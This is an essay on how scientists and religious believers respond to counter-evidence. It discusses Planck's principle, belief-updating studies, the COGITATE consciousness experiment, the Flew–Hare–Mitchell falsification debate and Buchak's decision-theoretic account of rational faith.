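If Planck was right, older scientists should be slower to accept new theories. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this on Darwin's theory, using the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, and 1869. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, reports that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution, though other summaries report a small effect. The journal also mentions a study of geologists in which the older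 ones accepted plate tectonics sooner than the younger ones.

With a sample of only 78 people, a study would miss a weak correlation of 0.2 between age and acceptance more often than not. Scientists who put their opinions of evolution in writing may also have been unusual. But the result counts against a strong version of Planck's claim, and any of the 78 who came round to evolution is a counterexample to it.

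Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a different part of the claim, that fields change after their leaders die. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Using a computer program that compares the content of articles, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They matched these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive, and compared how the number of papers changed in each group.

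After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 15%. This increase was largest, at about 38%, among papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations, and there was no increase in the least cited quarter. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

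The stars had not blocked outsiders in any obvious way. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award government grants, and only another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist, or at least expected to gain little by it.

This supports Planck only in part, because Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and did not measure beliefs. They also found that the newcomers' work did not necessarily contradict the prevailing view. A star could have been open to evidence and still have put outsiders off. Their study covers ordinary biomedical research, whereas Planck was probably thinking of upheavals like the one he helped start in physics. They note that tests on such upheavals have given little support to the idea that established scientists resist longer.

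### How far do psychologists move?

In a doctoral dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) tested directly whether scientists change their minds by questioning 1,096 psychologists before and after they saw new evidence. Each read summaries of up to three published experiments, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (larger than a tenth of a standard deviation). Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the results of large replications and answered again.

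McDiarmid compared their answers with those of an ideal Bayesian who started from the same beliefs and trusted the replication completely. In one of his examples, a psychologist thinks an effect is probably about 0.25 standard deviations and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting the two estimates by precision gives 0.07, and her probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 should fall to 27%.

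| Direction of the replication evidence | Average belief before | Average belief after | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the effect | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| In favour of the effect | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved only about 60% of the way to the benchmark when the evidence was against the effect, and about 40% of the way when it was in favour. Lowering confidence from 63% to 28%, as they did, would be correct if the evidence were about four times more probable when the effect is trivial than when it is not. Lowering it to the benchmark of 5% would be correct if the evidence were about thirty times more probable.

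Some of the shortfall may have been sensible. A psychologist who suspects that a replication has a hidden flaw should update less than someone who trusts it completely, and Bailey's figures show that published error bars are often too small. If the standard error in McDiarmid's example were really 0.1 instead of 0.05, the right answer would be 57%, not 27%. When psychologists gave the replication the highest possible ratings, McDiarmid found that their average belief after bad news was 17%, against a benchmark of 4%. That is closer to the benchmark, though someone can rate a study highly and still doubt its error bars.

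Another explanation is that psychologists are bad at combining results. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, researchers judged a theory from the results of four experiments. Only about 2% reasoned as Bayes' theorem requires, and many just counted the significant results. If two of the four experiments give significant results, counting suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced. But suppose each experiment has an 80% chance of a significant result if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Getting exactly two significant results is then about eleven times more probable if the theory is true, provided that nobody has hidden any failures.

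McDiarmid found little sign that psychologists were protecting their favourite results. Those who had predicted how they would respond to various outcomes changed their confidence slightly more than they had predicted. People with a greater personal stake in an effect lowered their confidence more on average, mainly because they had started with more. Among people who started equally confident, final confidence was about two percentage points higher for each step on a five-point scale of personal investment. Expertise in bias made no difference, but people who scored higher on intellectual humility changed their confidence a little more.

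These results are encouraging, but most of the participants were judging other people's experiments. It is easier to lower one's confidence in a stranger's finding than to admit that decades of one's own work were based on a mistake.

### Two theories of consciousness on trial

In 2018 researchers met in Seattle to plan a contest between two theories of consciousness, with their leading supporters taking part. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had long promoted such "adversarial collaborations", in which rivals agree in advance on a test. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene defends, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays an important role. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system integrates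 information, and in people this happens mainly at the back of the brain.

In the experiment, participants looked at pictures that stayed on a screen for different lengths of time. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity, called ignition, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since each event changes what the person is conscious of. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized for as long as the picture was visible. The team, the Cogitate Consortium, registered in advance the predictions, the methods and what each result would mean. The University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* says this was to prevent people from explaining away the results afterwards.

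The theories' supporters helped to write the predictions, but other researchers did most of the data collection and analysis. The roles were not fully separate. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of integrated information theory and the head of one of the sites that recorded brain activity.

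The consortium published its results in Nature in April 2025, and they were unfavorable to both theories. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) reports that the team tested 256 people with three ways of measuring brain activity. The team did not find the sustained synchronization that integrated information theory predicted. The prefrontal cortex held some information about the pictures people saw, but important features were missing, and the team could not confirm the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when a picture vanished.

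Supporters of integrated information theory nevertheless concluded that the results favored their overall claim about the back of the brain. Two of their three registered predictions had succeeded, since information about the pictures was clearest there and activity lasted as long as the picture did. But the visual areas are at the back of the brain, so information about pictures would be expected there under many other theories too. The failed prediction about synchronization was more distinctive. Supporters of workspace theory could likewise say that participants may not have noticed when the pictures vanished, because their task didn't require it. This could be true, but the missing burst still counts at least slightly against the theory. Such explanations, like Le Verrier's unseen planets, are worth something only if someone tests them.

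Kahneman had predicted this. In the Monash Lens article *How does consciousness work?*, the philosopher Tim Bayne recalls that Kahneman told the team not to expect anyone to change their mind, however decisive the results. Oscar Ferrante, one of the researchers, said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that the aim had never been to change the minds of the people who proposed the theories, and that one project is not enough to do that.

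However, a theorist who keeps defending a theory may still have lost some confidence in it. Scientists also concede particular claims more readily than whole theories. In 1998 Christof Koch, who supports integrated information theory, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded the bet, which Nautilus attributes partly to the consortium's results, but he did not give up the theory.

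Some outsiders reacted more harshly. After the consortium first announced its results in 2023, many experts signed an open letter saying that integrated information theory was not scientific. The timing was odd because one of the theory's predictions had just failed, though a theory can make a testable prediction about the brain and still have an untestable core. In October 2026 the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale made this criticism of grand theories of consciousness in general. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, quotes their complaint that "negative findings become 'implementation problems'" and that both theories survived largely intact. They prefer experiments such as one that Owen's team published in 2006, when most doctors assumed that patients in a vegetative state had no awareness. The team asked one such patient to imagine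 playing tennis, and her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did.

Two members of the consortium, Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, have drawn another conclusion. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), they argue that researchers have been wrong to assume that waking experience is a continuous stream. If they are right, people may not be conscious of a picture the whole time they look at it, and both theories' predictions about duration would need to be reconsidered. Their argument could rescue either theory, but it is also a real change of mind, because Fallon and Pitts helped design the original test.

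A second experiment, described in the Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE*, may help to settle this. It uses a video game with background pictures that players sometimes notice and sometimes miss, so researchers can compare seen and unseen pictures without making the unseen ones fainter. In *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (May 2026), Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues reported using the game to identify two stages in how the brain becomes aware of something.

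### Who has to be open-minded?

Bayne thinks stubborn theorists can be useful. Nobody knows which approach to consciousness is right, so it is better for researchers to try several, and people work hard on approaches they believe in. Kuhn suggested in 1969 that disagreement about how to apply shared values lets a community spread its risks. If everyone took up each new theory at once, no one would develop the old ones, and if no one ever took up a new theory, there would be no revolutions. Even Popper, in the collection that Lakatos helped to edit, wrote that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how good their theories are.

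Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but doctors have tried the new one on only ten people. There is a 17% chance that it cured fewer than five of them. If that happened and every doctor sensibly goes back to the old treatment, nobody will discover the mistake. But if one stubborn doctor gives the new treatment to another 100 patients, there is a 97% chance that it will cure more than half of them.

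In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, looked for bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none, probably because he used the wrong stain. Most researchers lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to introduce computer simulations of scientific communities. He found that when all the scientists see each other's results at once, they can settle on the worse of two treatments too early, and that stubborn members can prevent this. But stubbornness can delay agreement for a very long time if the scientists also seldom hear from each other.

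In these cases someone in the community needs to keep testing the idea, but nobody has to believe it to do that. A doctor who thought the new treatment was probably worse could still see that ten patients were too few and run a larger trial. Stubborn belief helps get such trials done, since believers volunteer to run them, but believers are also most likely to explain away a bad result. The consortium dealt with this by letting believers make the predictions and having mostly other people check them.

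Such arrangements still depend on some people being open-minded. A court can reach a fair verdict even if its lawyers never concede a point, as long as its jurors can be persuaded. In science, the jurors are students choosing what to work on, reviewers, and researchers in neighbouring fields. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study were mostly in this position, and they did revise their beliefs, though not by enough. Azoulay and colleagues' results show that a field can also lose good work when outsiders are reluctant to challenge its leader, even if she has done nothing to stop them.

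Belonging to an open-minded community does not make a stubborn scientist's belief any better supported. A neuroscientist who would keep her theory whatever the experiments showed has faith in it, in the sense that she resists counter-evidence, even if her colleagues learn a great deal from her work.

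## Can faith be open to evidence?

Many religious people say that suffering troubles their faith but that they keep it anyway. To a critic, this can sound like an admission that no evidence would change their minds. In 1950 the British philosopher Antony Flew, then an atheist, developed this criticism into an argument, and two Oxford philosophers, R. M. Hare and Basil Mitchell, answered him. *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971) contains all three contributions, each built around a short story.

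### The invisible gardener

Two explorers come upon a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says that a gardener must look after it, and the other says there is no gardener. They keep watch and see nobody. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The first explorer decides that the gardener is invisible, has no scent and feels no shocks. The second finally asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one.

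Flew's point was about meaning. To assert something is to deny its opposite, so a sentence that denies nothing asserts nothing. A believer might say that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of throat cancer and God does nothing that anyone can see, the believer explains that God's love is not merely human love. With each such explanation the claim rules out less, until it dies "the death by a thousand qualifications". Flew asked believers what would have to happen to disprove God's love or existence. He went further than Popper, who thought that an unfalsifiable claim could still be true.

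Law (2023), in *Antony Flew on Religious Language*, thinks Flew was wrong about what such believers are doing. He considers creationists who would never give up their belief that the universe is about 6,000 years old. They explain the order of the fossils by saying that Noah's flood buried simple sea creatures first, and humans last because they were clever enough to escape for longest. The explanation is bad but intelligible, and if the creationists were asserting nothing, geologists would have nothing to reject. Law adds that anyone with a lot invested in a claim, such as a tobacco company's employee or a scientist who has spent her career on one theory, may explain away the evidence against it, but nobody concludes that what the employee says about cancer is meaningless.

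Flew's question is therefore a better test of the person than of the sentence, and some believers can answer it. In *A response to Flew on religion and falsifiability*, the physicist Steane (2026) lists sixteen things that could count against his Christian commitment. One is historical evidence that Jesus's body was never in the tomb, or that someone identified it elsewhere. Others include proof that forgiveness harms people and an atheist society so just and happy that Jesus's message could not improve it.

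Steane's list shows that his commitment has content, but the items differ in what they would disprove. Evidence about the tomb bears directly on whether the resurrection happened, yet Steane says he would probably carry on following Jesus "in a forlorn sort of way". Evidence that forgiveness does harm would be a good reason to stop practising it, but God could still exist. That would not bother Steane much, because he thinks religion is a way of life and prefers "follower" to "believer". He also fairly asks atheists what would convince them that they were wrong. An atheist who can't think of anything has the same problem as the first explorer.

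### The lunatic and the steering wheel

Hare conceded that Flew's argument succeeded on its own terms, so he took a different approach. He imagined a lunatic who is convinced that all dons (university teachers) want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, but he says their kindness only shows how cunning they are. Nothing a don could do would count against his theory, so by Flew's test he asserts nothing. Yet he plainly differs from other people in a way that matters. Hare called this difference a "blik", a word he made up for a basic attitude that no evidence can confirm or refute. He insisted that sane people also have a blik about dons, and that theirs is better than the lunatic's.

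Hare then gave the example of his trust in the steel of his car's steering. He could imagine losing this trust and never driving again. No number of safe journeys or laboratory tests would restore it, because the steering could still fail next time. He credited Hume with showing that all our dealings with the world depend on a blik of this kind. If Hare was right, a driver's trust in steel and a scientist's trust in nature both resemble religious faith.

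The example of steel doesn't support this. Safe journeys can't prove that the steering will hold, but they are evidence that it will, and a broken rod is evidence that it won't. Engineers break samples of steel to find out how much load the steel can bear, and a driver whose steering failed twice would stop trusting the car. The lunatic's belief doesn't respond to evidence in this way. If a don's kindness made a plot more likely, rudeness would have to make it less likely, and the lunatic presumably wouldn't accept that.

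Law describes a related objection from the theologian John Hick. Hare calls one blik sane and the other insane, but if neither asserts anything, he has no grounds for preferring one to the other. We think the student is deluded because we have good evidence that the dons are harmless. In that case, his belief is simply false.

Hare's better example is the belief that everything happens by pure chance. Nothing that happened could contradict this belief, but people who held it could not explain, predict or plan anything. They would resemble the person who gives every possible sequence of results equal weight. So Hare seems right about the assumption that the past is any guide to the future, which nobody gets from experience, but wrong about steel, which we trust because of how it has behaved.

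Belief in God could be a blik in this sense if it made no difference to what anyone expected to happen. In *Theology & Falsification*, an essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary, Flew called Hare's reply the most radical he had received. He credited it with inspiring "religion without propositions", which the philosopher D. Z. Phillips developed most fully. This protects religion from counter-evidence by giving up the idea that religion makes claims. Most Christians would be unwilling to give up that idea, since their creeds say that particular things happened in Jerusalem.

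### The partisan and the stranger

Mitchell, a Christian, agreed with Flew that religious statements are assertions. He also thought that pain counts against the claim that God loves people, which is why theologians face the problem of evil. But he denied that believers must let it count decisively.

In Basil Mitchell's story, a partisan in an occupied country spends a night talking with a stranger. The stranger says that he secretly commands the resistance and asks the partisan to have faith in him whatever happens. The partisan is deeply impressed and promises to trust him. They never talk privately again. Sometimes the stranger helps the resistance, and sometimes the partisan's friends see him in police uniform, handing their comrades over to the enemy. The partisan still says, "He is on our side." When his friends ask what the stranger would have to do to convince him otherwise, he refuses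 to answer.

The partisan differs from Hare's lunatic in two ways: he had a reason for his trust in the first place, and he admits that the stranger's behaviour counts against it. Mitchell thought that a claim like the partisan's could be held in at least three ways:

1. as a provisional hypothesis, which the person will discard if experience tells against it;
2. as an article of faith, to which the person has a commitment that survives some contrary experience;
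3. as an empty formula, which experience doesn't affect and which makes no difference to the person's life.

Basil Mitchell said that a Christian cannot treat God's love as a provisional hypothesis, but is always in danger of letting it become an empty formula. The partisan in his parable, who trusts a stranger, can avoid that danger only if he feels the full force of the conflict between his trust and what he sees.

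Feeling the conflict is not enough, however, if his confidence never changes. Suppose that after their conversation his credence that the stranger is on his side is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. He then sees the stranger hand over a prisoner, which is three times as probable if the stranger is a traitor. His credence should fall to 0.86. A second, independent incident of this kind should lower it to 0.68, and a third to 0.41. Together, the three incidents make it more likely than not that the stranger is a traitor, unless he has also given enough help to offset them. The stranger's warning makes some odd behaviour less surprising, but not by much, because a traitor would have given the same warning.

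Mitchell's phrase "count decisively" is therefore ambiguous. If he meant that no single event should end the partisan's trust, he was describing someone who can respond properly to evidence. But if he meant that no accumulation of events should end it, he was describing someone who resists counter-evidence and feels uneasy about it. He probably meant something closer to the first, since he admitted that the partisan's position could become "just silly", although he thought nobody could say in advance when this would happen.

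Scientists don't always treat their theories as provisional hypotheses either. Astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades even though it didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. But they also searched for an undiscovered planet that might have explained the discrepancy, whereas the partisan in Basil Mitchell's parable won't test the stranger he trusts.

Flew replied that the partisan can make excuses for the stranger because the stranger is only human. A double agent may have to hand over one prisoner to save ten, but an omnipotent God would not face such a choice. Believers often answer that God may have reasons we cannot understand, and perhaps he does. But if his reasons are so far beyond us that a child's illness is no evidence about his love either way, then neither is a child's recovery. Someone who gives thanks for the recovery as a sign of God's love has to count the illness as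 evidence against it.

### Clifford's ship and James's exception

One night's conversation is little evidence on which to risk other people's lives, and Clifford would have asked whether the partisan had any right to believe the stranger. His 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is no longer safe. An inspection would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms and trusts Providence to protect the emigrants on board. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe, but it sinks and he collects the insurance money.

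Clifford held the shipowner responsible for the deaths, however sincerely he believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence before him. In Clifford's view, the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though nobody would have found out. Clifford concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The story makes a strong case against the shipowner, who could have ordered an inspection, but it applies less clearly to someone who must decide with no prospect of learning more.

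William James took up such cases in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*. He argued that people may let their feelings decide what they believe when the evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if the person finds both options believable. It is forced if the person cannot avoid choosing. James did not count the choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one as forced, because a person can stay at home. A choice is momentous if the opportunity is important and may never come again, like an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. James thought religious belief could meet all these conditions, because a person who waits for proof loses the benefits of belief just as surely as one who rejects it.

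James did not think scientific questions usually meet these conditions. A chemist may find a hypothesis believable enough to spend a year testing it, but if the experiments are inconclusive, he has lost only his time. Nothing forces him to believe or disbelieve the hypothesis, because he can say he doesn't know whether it is true. He can also repeat the experiment. James advised people in this position to keep weighing the reasons for and against.

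Some choices in medicine are forced and momentous. A doctor whose patient may die tonight must either give him penicillin or not, and waiting for a laboratory report amounts to not giving it. But she only has to choose a treatment, and she can give penicillin with a credence of 0.7 that it will work. James also discussed cases in which belief helps to make itself true, as when someone makes a friend by first assuming that the other person likes him. The doctor's case is different, because raising her credence to 0.95 would not make the penicillin kill streptococci any faster.

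### Deciding before looking

Buchak's account of faith accepts something like Clifford's rule for credences and applies James's exception to actions. She gives a formal definition in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (Buchak, 2012). For a claim X and an act A, a person has faith that X, expressed by A, if and only if

1. she performs A;
2. A is a risk on X, which means that for some alternative B she prefers A to B if X is true, and B to A if X is false; and
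3. she prefers to commit herself to A before examining further evidence, rather than to examine the evidence and then decide.

For example, when you tell a friend a secret, you take the risk that he won't keep it. Suppose Ann and Erin both have a credence of 0.9 that Dan will keep a secret. Ann tells him hers at once. Erin asks someone else whether Dan is trustworthy, hears that he is, and then tells him. Both started with the same credence and both told him, but only Ann has shown faith in Dan. Similarly, a husband who hires a detective to follow his wife doesn't have faith that she is faithful, even if he thinks it very likely. Buchak thinks he also lacks faith if he opens an envelope that he knows will show whether she has been having an affair.

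Under Buchak's definition, people with faith can look at evidence. A Christian can study the historical case for the resurrection to persuade others, and still have faith if his churchgoing doesn't depend on what he finds. The definition also doesn't require anyone to believe beyond the evidence. Buchak rejects the view that faith means raising one's credence above what the evidence supports, partly because few people could knowingly do this. She also rejects the view that it means starting with a credence of 1, because someone who leaps in faith is aware that it could turn out badly, and a person with a credence of 1 would not see any risk.

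When Coyne criticized Buchak's account on his blog, she answered in *Lara Buchak replies* (2013) that she had not meant that faith could be rational without a sufficiently high credence. She also objected that Kaufmann's definition of faith is too narrow, because a man can have faith in his wife even if every reasonable person would agree with him about her.

### What a free test is worth

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under the standard theory of rational choice, nobody should prefer to decide before looking at the evidence if looking takes no money, time or effort. Under that theory, people should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

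Suppose a chemist has a compound that may kill resistant bacteria, and she is deciding whether to spend five years developing it. Success is worth +10 to her and failure −10, and not trying is worth 0. If her credence that the compound works is 0.8, starting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose that she can first run a free test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the compound works. There is a 72% chance that the compound works and passes, and a 2% chance that it doesn't work but passes anyway. If it fails the test, her credence drops to 0.31, so she gives up and gets 0. Testing first is therefore worth

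0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 7.

The test is worth one point because it could save her from a mistake. If her initial credence is instead 0.99, starting at once is worth 9.8. Her credence would still be 0.92 if the compound failed the test, so she would go ahead anyway. Testing first is therefore worth 9.8 too, so the test adds no value.

In general, someone who decides without looking has to choose one act for every possible result, while someone who looks can choose the best act for each. Writing EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a after result e, and Σ for the sum over all results, Good's theorem says that

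Someone who sees a result e before choosing an act a has at least as high an expected utility as someone who must choose without seeing it, if seeing the result takes no time or money: Σ P(e) × [the highest EU(a | e) for that result] ≥ the highest value of [Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)] for any single act. Here P(e) is the probability of the result, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of the act given that result.

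The left side cannot be smaller than the right, because a person who looks can always ignore what she sees. It is larger if some possible result would make a different act better.

The theorem assumes that gathering evidence has no downside. Suppose instead that the test takes a year and a competitor is catching up, so success after the test is worth only 8. The table shows the value of each plan.

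| Credence that the compound works | Start at once | Free test first | Test first, with a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

With a credence of 0.6 the chemist should test despite the delay, but from 0.8 upwards she should start at once. Buchak thinks faith is rational mainly in cases like the second, where waiting would reduce the value of acting, the person already has a high credence, and any evidence against the claim would probably be inconclusive. If the test were always accurate, the chemist would do better to wait even with a credence of 0.8, since testing would be worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. In *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, Buchak says that faith tends to be rational when someone has already gathered a lot of evidence, and compares this to climbing a ladder before kicking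 it away.

Buchak also considers that a wife may be hurt that her husband opened the envelope. Buchak suspects that the wife's real complaint would be that he thought worse of her than his evidence justified, or cared too little about the marriage. This problem seldom arises in science, because the things scientists test usually can't be hurt by being doubted.

Buchak goes further and argues that people can sometimes rationally refuse free evidence. She thinks expected utility is too strict, because a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. For example, the chemist could value a plan by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability instead of the probability itself. With a credence of 0.95, starting at once is then worth −10 + 0.95² × 20 = 8.05. If the compound failed the free test, her credence would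 fall to 0.68, which is too low for someone so cautious to continue. Her plan to test first then has three possible outcomes, and is worth

−10 + 0.995² × 10 + 0.855² × 10 = 7.21.

She therefore prefers not to look. She worries that the result could be misleading, because if the compound fails the test, there is still a 68% chance that it works.

This reasoning is valid, but it depends on her expecting to act on the result. If she could look and go ahead regardless, looking would do her no harm. She refuses the information because she foresees that she would later act on it in a way she now disapproves of. Some people, like Buchak, will see this as a reason to allow faith, and others will see it as a reason to reject Buchak's theory of risk. The second conclusion seems more natural when other people bear the risk. Clifford's shipowner, for example, could have used the same reasoning to refuse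 an inspection, since it might condemn a sound ship.

### Opening the envelope

Faith often has to last beyond the first decision, so Buchak later added that a person with faith is willing to follow through even when she receives evidence against the claim. In *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* (Buchak, 2017), she argues that this willingness lets people carry out long, risky projects they might otherwise abandon.

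The philosophers Daniel Howard-Snyder and Daniel McKaughan make this staying power central to their account of faith. In *Faith and resilience* (2021), they say that to have faith in someone for something is to be disposed to rely on them for it, and to keep relying on them when this becomes difficult, because of a positive attitude towards their coming through. They think this distinguishes faith from trust. We trust a pharmacist to have our medicine, but if she has run out, we go to another one. If a man would stop relying on his wife the first time she let him down, however, he doesn't seem to have faith in her, even if he says he does.

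Faith can face difficulties other than counter-evidence. *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak* (Howard-Snyder and McKaughan, 2022) gives the example of a recent convert in C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters* who finds that prayer has become dull and his feelings have gone cold. He has learned nothing new about whether God exists. If he keeps praying, he is resilient without resisting any evidence.

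Howard-Snyder and McKaughan also deny that faith requires leaving the envelope closed. A husband may intend to stay married, open the envelope hoping it will clear his wife, and be willing to reconsider if it doesn't. If it does clear her, it vindicates his faith. Buchak could reply that he would have shown more faith by not needing to look. That is true of some marriages, but it would be odd to say he has no faith at all while he still relies on his wife and hopes for the best.

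*Evidence-Seeking as an Expression of Faith* (Dormandy, 2018) argues that looking for evidence can even be a way of showing faith. Its example elaborates on the story of Job, a good man who loses his children, his wealth and his health, and demands that God explain himself. In this version, Job wants to keep worshipping God, but not if he finds good reason to believe that God is unjust, and he seeks an explanation partly to decide whether to continue. He knows that the answer could destroy his faith, but he thinks he may lose it anyway if he does nothing. Asking is his last chance to save it, and he asks because he still hopes that God is just.

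Buchak's account may have room for this, since she allows a person to have faith in a claim with respect to one act but not another. Job takes a risk on God's being just when he confronts God without first checking that it is safe. He therefore has faith expressed by the confrontation, even if he lacks faith expressed by future worship. But Buchak would then have to say that Job no longer has the second kind of faith, which Dormandy thinks he has to an unusual degree.

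Dormandy also argues that Job's faith is better than that of his friends. They assume that God must be in the right and that Job must have done something to deserve his suffering, though they have seen no sign of it. She compares them to courtiers who applaud a monarch for torturing a loyal colleague, which is flattery that would insult a just monarch. At the end of the Book of Job, God rebukes the friends and says that Job has spoken rightly. Dormandy concludes that the best faith combines loyalty with integrity, which includes a concern for getting the facts right. On this view, someone who protects a belief about God from all evidence has a defective faith by religious standards as well as scientific ones.

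*The Moral and Evidential Requirements of Faith* (Malcolm, 2019) argues that faith doesn't require going beyond the evidence, but that moral demands can justify keeping it despite counter-evidence. This is plausible when others accuse a friend of theft, since friends owe each other some patience. It's much harder to see how anyone could have a moral duty to keep faith in a scientific hypothesis when the evidence counts against it.

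### Faith in a hypothesis and in a project

A scientist can hold a hypothesis in any of Mitchell's three ways. She might drop it after one bad result, keep it after several while admitting that they count against it, or repeat it in grant applications long after it has stopped affecting what she does. As Laudan emphasized, pursuing a hypothesis doesn't require believing it, so faith can affect her work without affecting her credence.

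Suppose the chemist began at once with a credence of 0.8 that the compound works, and four years later it fails a test that is right 90% of the time. Her credence should drop to 0.31. But with only a year left, giving up is worth 0 as before, while she would now lose only 4 more if the project failed. Continuing is worth 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 4, or about 0.3, so she should carry on. She is following through despite counter-evidence, as Buchak's later account requires, but she now thinks that the compound probably doesn't work. If she continued only because she could not bear to have wasted four years, she would be deciding badly, though her credence could still be correct.

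Whether she has faith also depends on the act in question. She may be ready to spend five years on the compound without another test, yet refuse to give it to any patient until she has tested it thoroughly. Buchak makes a similar point about a theologian who devotes herself to studying God without first verifying that God exists. Her study is both an act of faith and a search for evidence.

The American observatory LIGO searched for gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, from 2002 to 2010 without finding any. Its physicists then installed more sensitive detectors, which picked up a wave in September 2015. Their persistence met Buchak's conditions fairly well. They already had strong indirect evidence that the waves existed, and finding none was only weak evidence against them because the early detectors would probably have missed the waves even if they were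 there.

The physicists had staked years of work on the existence of gravitational waves, but they were less trusting of individual signals and had agreed to let their colleagues try to fool them. In September 2010 a few members of the team secretly added a fake signal to the data. The others, knowing it might be fake, spent about six months analysing it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. Then the team's leaders opened what they called "the envelope" and revealed that the signal was fake.

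Clinical trials often have a similar arrangement. If investigators check for a significant result five times as the data come in, and stop as soon as they find one, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of seeming to work, instead of the usual 5%. So they commit in advance to treating a certain number of patients, and an independent committee checks the results along the way. The committee can stop the trial early if the evidence passes a strict threshold, which it has also set in advance. Completing the trial does not express faith in the drug, since the trial is worth running whether or not the drug works. But the investigators have said beforehand how much evidence would be enough, which Mitchell thought the partisan could not do.

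A person can be open to evidence and still care about the outcome. James thought that someone with no interest in the result would make a hopeless investigator, and that the best investigator combines an eager interest in one side with "an equally keen nervousness" about deceiving himself. A chemist who badly wants her compound to kill bacteria, for example, should probably have someone else count the surviving colonies.

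## Is it faith to believe science on trust?

In Nature's *Sometimes science must give way to religion*, Daniel Sarewitz, an atheist who studies science policy, wrote that belief in the Higgs boson is "an act of faith, not of rationality" for anyone who cannot follow the mathematics. He had visited the temples of Angkor in Cambodia in July 2012, the month when physicists at CERN announced that they had found the particle. A carving there shows gods and demons churning a "sea of milk" to make an elixir of immortality. Sarewitz compared it with a New York Times article that described the field behind the Higgs as "a cosmic molasses" that gives particles their mass. He found both images a bit ridiculous, and thought people prefer the molasses only because they grew up believing that physicists are more reliable than Hindu priests.

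The molasses comparison helps readers picture the Higgs, but it isn't evidence for it. Readers believe in the Higgs because physicists say they found it. Coyne replied to Sarewitz that two independent teams had confirmed the boson with a giant accelerator, whereas nobody has any evidence for the sea of milk. But the teams have that evidence, and evidentialism requires people to have evidence of their own. Most people who believe in the Higgs have never seen the data.

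### Physicists take each other's word too

Most physicists haven't seen much of the data either. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) reproduces the first page of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Their team put about 50 person-years into the equipment and another 50 into collecting data, then split into five groups that searched millions of photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Hardwig says that many co-authors on such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the accelerator.

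Sarewitz is therefore wrong to separate faith from rationality by whether a person can follow the mathematics of the Higgs. A physicist who can follow it still has to trust other people that the detectors worked. If that trust is faith, nobody could do modern physics without faith, and it can hardly be the opposite of rationality. Hardwig points out that a person who insisted on checking everything for himself would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, and concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

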